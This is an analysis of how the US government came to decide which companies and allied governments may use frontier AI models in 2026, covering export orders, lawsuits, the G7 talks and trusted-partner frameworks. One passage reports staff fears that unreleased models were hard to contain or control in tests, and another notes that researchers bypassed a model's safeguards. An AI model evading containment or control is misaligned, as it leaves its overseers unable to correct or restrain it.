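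These decisions also give companies a role in foreign policy. Anthropic defended its ownership rule by saying that AI should "serve US and allied strategic interests". Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control, because it distributes an important technology along geopolitical lines. European officials had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos. Customers banned by Anthropic can submit an appeal form, but this doesn't help a government whose entire country is excluded.

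### NATO's access

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models. The access comes through Daybreak and NATO's Communications and Information Agency. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reported that NATO personnel had built AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

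Several European governments have their own access, through bodies including France's cybersecurity agency, national agencies in Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry (Zorz, 2026, *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*). Polish researchers used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment, and MikroTik released fixes. The EU's cybersecurity agency and its response team examined 27 software projects with models from several developers. The software's maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed.

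These results suggest that the access helps allies defend themselves. They also show NATO starting to depend on OpenAI, which could give the company or the US government some leverage if the work became hard to move to another supplier. NATO has reason to keep considering other suppliers, and the head of its communications agency said that experience with OpenAI's models would help it "evaluate competing solutions".

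### Models that stay inside the company

Even NATO can use only the models OpenAI is willing to offer. Anthropic and OpenAI both have stronger models than those available to customers. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff used both models heavily for programming and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2 and that it routinely trains experimental versions for internal use.

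By November, some staff wanted this to become normal practice for the strongest models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their best models, which had been very difficult to contain or control in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

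Vetting customers can keep a model away from criminals and hostile governments, but the employees were worried about what the model itself might do, even for a well-meaning user. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove that danger either. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

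If the companies kept their best models to themselves, their own staff would become the top tier of access, above NATO and the largest American banks. A company could use its model to build a better one, or sell what the model produces, such as scientific results or business software, without selling access. It might then compete with its own customers, who would have only weaker models.

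## What happened when the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026?

Until June 2026, Anthropic decided for itself which foreign customers could use its models. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in its Glasswing programme. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner to use either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

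### Three letters in 18 days

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time as an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company, in confidence, that specified exports now need a licence. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence "until further notice" to export the models to any country or release them to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. American export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a French engineer with a green card could still use Fable 5, but a colleague on a temporary work visa could not, even in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

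The reported trigger was a finding by Amazon researchers that they could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by lawyers who represented one of Anthropic's customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it also cut off Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

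The same day, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases of frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law.

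On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Four days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what the company would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

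Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick called the organisations "certain trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press. Those that regained access were American, but exempting their foreign employees meant that Anthropic could restore the model to a whole organisation without checking each employee's nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

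Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his explanation that the bureau had evaluated the risks the models "now presented". In the third letter he listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

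Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a stricter filter, which also interrupted more legitimate programming work. Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, the company had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government over its other partners, at home and abroad, although none of them legally needed a licence by then. The government thus kept some influence over access after giving up formal control.

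### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, a regulation, lets the department send a letter requiring a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

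To apply either one, the department first had to show that export law let it control an AI model. That law covers goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had applied to model weights. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that people needed Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use.

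The harder problem was to show that using a model counts as exporting it. When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to correct some code, the model's weights stay in an American data centre, and only the corrected code crosses the border. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that remote use of software is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

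The same difficulty arises when the programmer is a Canadian visiting Boston. American rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, someone who uses Fable never sees its weights, design or source code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights.

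The government's best reply is probably that a model's answers give away some of its technology because they can be used for distillation. However, the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a release of technology.

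The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, which is to treat an individual answer as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It would support restrictions on particular kinds of answer better than it supports Lutnick's order, which covered two models and every use of them.

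Lutnick also applied a rule about certain countries' military intelligence services to users in London and Tokyo. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern, but call the cutoff's worldwide reach unprecedented. The government could reply that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agency might open an account through a company in Japan. That risk supports stricter checks on foreign accounts more strongly than it supports cutting off a Japanese hospital whose identity Anthropic has already verified.

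In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, because an is-informed letter does not go through the same process as a licence application (S&P Global (2026)). This may not settle the matter, because the four House members had asked about a separate duty in the 2018 act to consult other agencies and notify the public before identifying an emerging technology. His answer does not explain why the department could skip those steps when it relied on the act.

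### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote use. The House passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they could not legally import.

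The 2018 act lets the department control exports, re-exports and transfers. The bill would add remote access to that list and let the department issue licences and impose penalties for it. According to a summary by Congress's research service, reproduced by Congress Docket, remote access means a foreign person's use of an item under American jurisdiction over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. Under that definition, if the model ran in Virginia, both the programmer in Toronto and the Canadian in Boston would be using it remotely.

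The bill would not itself restrict any AI model. The department would still have to decide which models to control and show that they were items under its jurisdiction, but it could no longer lose a case simply because the weights had stayed in the United States. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, describes a narrower Senate version meant to exclude low-risk software services. The bill was still pending on 25 June 2026, when the advocacy group FDD Action published its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

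Mayer Brown's lawyers argue that the bill's existence suggests the department lacked this authority in June. Their argument is stronger because the department had told companies for 17 years that it did not control such services. The bill alone would be weak evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a legal software company in San Jose, California, sued the US government on 23 June. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to annul the order and planned to ask the court to block it while the case continued.

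The company argued that the order exceeded the limits of the 2018 act and the law on emergency economic powers. It had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that AI models and their answers are "informational materials", like books and films, which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers. Lutnick had relied on export law, so that argument would matter more if a later administration tried to restrict a model through sanctions.

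Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The court never ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export. The published legal analyses lean against the government, but the Commerce Department could send another company the same kind of letter at any time, and that company would have to obey it while waiting for a judge to rule.

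### What users and allied governments lost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but fewer people than that lost something important. The model had been public for only three days, so few could have come to depend on abilities that only Fable 5 had. Customers faced an interruption and some wasted work, but most could return to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous public model, or switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

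Mythos 5 was harder to replace, because Anthropic rated it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order also interrupted Glasswing's expansion to organisations abroad. A water company that was using Mythos to search its control systems for flaws had to stop or continue with a weaker model. It is unclear how many of these organisations had already started this work.

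The Next Web also reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access while it was evaluating the two models. The institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the order interrupted an ally's work on the problem that worried American officials. The European Union was still negotiating for access to Mythos, so it lost the prospect of using the model rather than a tool it relied on.

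Woodward and Rogoyski observe that allied businesses and governments had no contractual remedy. According to Spencer Fane's lawyers, this is partly because contracts for online services typically give customers a credit for a short outage and may let them leave after a long one. The 18-day suspension fell between the two.

Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". This is weak evidence of lasting damage, because Legion said it in a lawsuit and access returned about a week later. The political effect on allies was larger than the practical one. The French government's advisory council on AI, quoted by Fried, called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch". European officials had discussed that danger for years, and now they had an example of it, carried out in one evening.

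### The talks at Évian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Évian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline. At the opening dinner on Monday, representatives of several countries raised wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick, according to a diplomat quoted by The Jerusalem Post. They discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, could use advanced American models despite the restrictions. A White House official said only that the administration had open communication with its allies and was still dealing with the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

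France pressed hardest for access. President Emmanuel Macron explored the trusted-partner idea with the other leaders and discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). He welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, Newsday (2026) reported. He also appealed to American commercial interests, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

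The European Union responded more mildly. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models, and praised American efforts to make companies release powerful ones responsibly. The Commission may have judged that public criticism would harm its own talks about Mythos, and it was asking for something that only Washington and Anthropic could give.

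President Trump said the talks with Anthropic were "going fine" and made no public promise to other governments. On Wednesday the leaders had lunch with 11 AI executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told Politico that nobody had raised the suspension "head-on" (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026). The participants talked instead about keeping AI away from China and agreeing on standards for frontier models. Mensch warned that whoever owns and enforces the standards can become unassailable in other countries. Mistral had its own reason to worry because it competes with the American companies.

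The G7 leaders did not publish a trusted-partner scheme, though Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the trusted-partner formula as a compromise reached at the summit. They adopted nine joint statements on subjects from Ukraine to cancer, none of them mainly about frontier AI. In the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central banks to study the risks and opportunities of AI, and asked a G7 group of cybersecurity experts to share more information about frontier models. They also called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", though that passage was mainly about energy and fertiliser.

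The leaders also agreed to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI, according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026). At his closing press conference, Macron announced a platform for democracies to cooperate on such standards and said ministers would meet in September to finish the work (Macron (2026), *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). None of this gave any country a right to use an American model. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) suggests that the other governments would still have welcomed the AI executives' apparent support for fair access.

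When Lutnick named the first trusted partners nine days later, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to American organisations. The allies' request may have contributed to the full withdrawal on 30 June, but Lutnick attributed it to the bureau's new risk assessment and Anthropic's commitments.

### Emergency measure, poor design or show of power?

Officials had a serious reason to act quickly. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. Nobody can undo the theft of secrets, while pausing a hosted model for a few days is much easier to reverse. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon.

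The government has not published that evaluation. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could do everything Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so the order could not have kept those abilities from China. Anthropic obviously wanted to minimise the problem, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Many outside security experts also sided with the company. On the public evidence, the danger justified an urgent investigation, but probably not a worldwide shutdown.

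The order was also badly matched to the danger. It restricted people by nationality, so even if Anthropic had been able to separate its users and obey fully, an American criminal could still have exploited the same weakness in Fable 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government had no standard way to check Amazon's claim and no proportionate remedy. Officials could, for instance, have given Anthropic a few days to repair the filter, or exempted verified hospitals and allied government agencies from the start. Rasser's explanation fits the evidence best because it holds even if the government's technical case was sound.

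Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain because the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The government was expected to fight the ruling. That dispute was a separate matter, however, and the ruling does not show why the Commerce Department acted in June. Lutnick addressed the 30 June letter to Tom Brown, another Anthropic executive, rather than to Amodei, with whom the administration had quarrelled. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity but does not rely on that theory.

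If the cutoff order was a demonstration of power, its clearest target was Anthropic. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for official tests. Some of these promises extended work that had begun before the order. Kessler said in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June. He was describing the cutoff order's value as a warning to other developers, though he said this after the event.

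The evidence that Washington meant to put pressure on allies is much weaker. Lutnick wrote about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, and his three letters made demands only of Anthropic. Within three days, he was talking with allies about access. Several European governments joined Pax Silica before the restrictions ended, but membership committed them to very little. Fried thinks Washington underestimated how strongly the allies would react, which would be odd if it had meant to provoke that reaction.

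The allies still learned that the United States could cut them off within hours and treat them no better than its rivals. A careless cut-off harms a country's hospitals as much as a deliberate one and may be harder to prevent. An ally can avoid deliberate punishment by giving Washington what it wants, but no concession by France or Japan would have stopped an order that began with a dispute over an American company's safeguards.

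## Who now decides which companies and governments are trusted?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose for themselves who would get their strongest models first. By July they were reportedly sharing that choice with the White House, which mostly made requests rather than legal orders. The process is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

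### What the executive order provides

An executive order directs federal agencies. It can impose new duties on private companies only if Congress has given the president that power, and this order cites no law that does so. It sets up a process that developers can choose to join.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires officials to design classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government select those partners together.

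Suppose a developer wants its partners to have a new model on 31 March. In February it could ask whether the model would count as covered. If the NSA's director decided that it would, officials could start using it on 1 March to look for flaws in federal systems. Meanwhile, they could agree with the company on a list of, say, 50 banks and utilities to receive it on 31 March. The order sets no date for everyone else to get access.

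Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period in the order comes before a model's release to partners, and that some press reports misread it as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners' early access can last, so a company and the government could in principle keep a model within that group indefinitely.

The order does not define a trusted partner, give criteria for choosing one or mention allies, but it does indicate whom the president wanted to help. It requires the government's cybersecurity agency to make security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", easier to get for federal, state and local bodies and for organisations that run critical infrastructure. The infrastructure operators it names include local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks.

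Two clauses limit the order's legal effect. The section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking the order. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that fails to become a trusted partner cannot sue under it.

The 30-day limit was a compromise. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May but cancelled it hours before it began (Tillipman, 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly called to object, arguing that the draft would slow American developers in the race with China. Some critics also feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that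 cut the government's access from 90 days to 30.

The order also moved the main decision from a civilian agency to an intelligence agency. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under public agreements since 2024. By May 2026 it had made similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 assessments. The order gives the centre's parent agency only a consulting role. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order.

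The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. Developers might not take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Holding sensitive details of many companies' models would also make federal systems a more attractive target for attackers.

### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

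The government asked for a restricted release before it had designed the voluntary process. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the White House had asked the company to start with a small number of government-approved partners. Gold's source said both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

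OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media. He told staff in a memo, quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that it was "not our preferred long term model". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

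The order did not provide for this kind of delay. It describes government access before partners get a model, while the request in June postponed the public release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that OpenAI executives said in a briefing on 26 June that the framework did not yet exist. Agencies had until 1 August to design it. Fear of being treated as Anthropic had been was probably not OpenAI's only reason for agreeing, since Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models.

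OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that officials had seen a list of names. But on 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) links the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle. The new approval requirement covers the partner lists of both Glasswing and Daybreak.

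Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an administration official's reply that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with the release of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had changed both its timing and its scope at the government's request. The official's statement is accurate only if agreeing to a White House request still counts as the company's own decision.

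Companies that wanted early access knew little about how it was granted. The Information called membership of the trusted-partner programme "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" but reported widespread confusion about it. A bank could meet all of OpenAI's published requirements for Daybreak and still not know whether officials would object, or on what grounds.

### The framework that outsiders cannot read

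Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it. The order made the tests and the threshold for a covered model secret, but not the framework itself. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that the details being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

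CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

Outsiders know about Trump's AI framework mainly from people who attended meetings about it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If the term means only the best model available, a developer a few months behind could release a dangerous model without review. If it means any model near the frontier, many more companies might have to talk to the NSA before a launch.

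Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that nothing in the framework restricts open-weight models after release. An American developer could therefore avoid the process by publishing its weights, though it would also give up most of the revenue from selling access.

The largest developers had some influence over the terms. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference during development, and the White House agreed. The order had directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and did not name customers, independent researchers or allied governments as participants.

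### The September accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a further set of promises, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on 29 September after a meeting with Trump. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, however, Basu (2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

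The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor and a public timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

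None of these commitments with deadlines covers who gets access to a model. They could still affect access indirectly if auditors shared their findings with foreign governments, which would then have some evidence about a company's safety from a source other than its staff or the NSA. The published deadlines do not require auditors to share their findings.

### Britain's testers lose access and regain it

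The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have let it test models before release, although no law required them to.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, releasing it only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the government to add domestic and foreign partners as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a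 model to the institute.

A senior American official said the United States should review the models first "because they're American companies". The government also wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the British institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June, so the policy cannot always have ruled out British testing before a launch. It may have meant only that American testers went first.

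The security argument for delaying access has some force when a model can find unknown software flaws. Any organisation that uses such a model before American agencies have fixed the flaws could leak what it learns, and a foreign government might keep a flaw secret for its own spies to use. The argument is weaker for Britain, one of Washington's closest intelligence partners. A delay also deprives American developers of a second group of expert testers when problems are easiest to fix.

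Britain wanted early access partly because it did not think developers should be the only judges of their own products. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was about to argue in a speech that developers could not be left to regulate themselves. Britain also had its own defences to consider. The heads of its three intelligence agencies had reportedly warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI to attack sensitive infrastructure. The government planned to use frontier models to protect its departments. Early access matters for defence because testers who first see a model on the day of its release cannot warn a hospital before attackers have the model too.

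On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after Narayan lobbied it privately, and that developers could again give the institute models before release. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented when Reuters asked them, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The early evidence for the reversal was therefore one newspaper's account, which did not establish whether Britain had offered anything in return or whether American testers would still go first.

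Accounts also differ on how firm the original instruction was. Politico described a request, while Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing their models. The difference matters less to the British testers, since Anthropic withheld the model anyway, than to accountability, because an informal request leaves no published decision that an ally could challenge. Britain's membership of Pax Silica did not prevent the interruption. If the Telegraph was right, a minister's private lobbying helped to end it, and many governments could not expect their lobbying to be received as well.

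### Europe has to persuade a company and a government

The European Union started from a weaker position than Britain, which wanted to restore an arrangement that had worked before. The EU could already use a specialised OpenAI model, but it was asking Anthropic for Mythos, a model it had never had access to.

Having more than one supplier helped the EU while the companies chose their own partners. It helps less if the White House must approve both companies' partners. Anthropic could then agree to admit a European agency and still have to wait for officials in Washington, who might want to secure American systems first or tie the decision to another dispute.

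NATO fared better, gaining access to OpenAI's models through Daybreak, one of the two programmes whose access lists reportedly needed government approval. If that practice still applied, American officials could have objected to NATO but did not. However, the United States is a NATO member and benefits directly when the alliance's networks are safer, so NATO's access is weak evidence of how officials would treat a request from the EU alone.

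### Is this licensing in all but name?

In a Center for American Progress article, Conner argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together amount to one. The government decides which standards a model must meet, who can have it early, and when the company may release it to the public. Conner sees the June action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model, and OpenAI's acceptance of limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later as a sign that the threat worked.

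The administration responds that companies take part voluntarily and that the process protects the country. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. A short period of early access could serve those aims by letting agencies fix their systems before attackers get a similar model. The companies also welcomed the order. Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

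A licence in the strict sense makes it unlawful to act without permission. A developer that ignored the framework and released its model would not break the law merely by doing so, but it would risk another letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence. The best evidence for Conner's view is Jeffrey Kessler's warning to Congress in July, in which he openly linked the department's power to restrict models with the order's voluntary process.

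Such a letter would directly restrict only foreign users. A developer that could reliably identify its American customers could keep serving them, which Anthropic could not do in June. The threat would still be serious for a company with many customers abroad, but it would not give the government complete control over releases at home. The clearest test would come if a developer refused a request and launched its model anyway. If the government then did nothing, the process would look much more voluntary than it does now.

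Conner mostly describes companies under pressure, but Just Security's essay criticizes how leading companies stand to gain. It says they help write rules that few others can see, borrow the government's authority and make it harder for competitors to enter the market. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems and that no laboratory should make such decisions alone.

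These accounts call for different remedies. Developers need protection from arbitrary orders if officials are coercing them, but if the two are working together to control the market, smaller firms and excluded customers need protection from both. So far there is some evidence for each account. OpenAI had to postpone a launch and complained publicly, but it also won changes to the framework alongside its two main rivals.

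### Compulsion through government contracts

Tillipman argues that the government can make the framework compulsory without a licensing law, because the leading developers want to sell to it. A federal agency buying an AI system can at first give extra credit to bidders whose models have gone through the government's tests, and later make the tests a requirement.

Suppose two firms offer a department software for handling benefit claims at the same price, but only one uses a model that the government has tested. A cautious official has reason to choose that one, because few departments can judge a frontier model's hacking abilities themselves. The other model's developer then loses business, even if it never dealt with the department directly. After a few such contracts, software firms may refuse to build on models the government hasn't tested.

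One precedent is FedRAMP, a programme for checking the security of cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, then became a practical condition for selling those services to the government, and Congress later put it into law. Contract terms can also reach companies further down the supply chain, as with an Energy Department clause on "unbiased" AI that applies to subcontractors at every level.

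Tillipman wrote in June, before the framework existed, and was predicting how agencies would use it. The prediction is plausible because it does not depend on hostility towards any company. Officials trying to avoid blame for a bad purchase could turn a voluntary test into a requirement.

### Favouritism, secrecy and the courts

A secret list of trusted partners would be easy to abuse. Conner gives the example of an administration that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It could also delay one developer's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos for legitimate reasons. But competitors and voters could not easily tell a security decision from a political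 one.

Favouritism can occur without corruption. Soon after Trump signed the order, the law firm A&O Shearman noted that the order set no criteria for trusted partners and advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early. Just Security's essay presents this as a sign of a patronage system. The advice would be sensible under any vague rule, but a large bank can follow it far more easily than the rural hospitals and local utilities that the order names.

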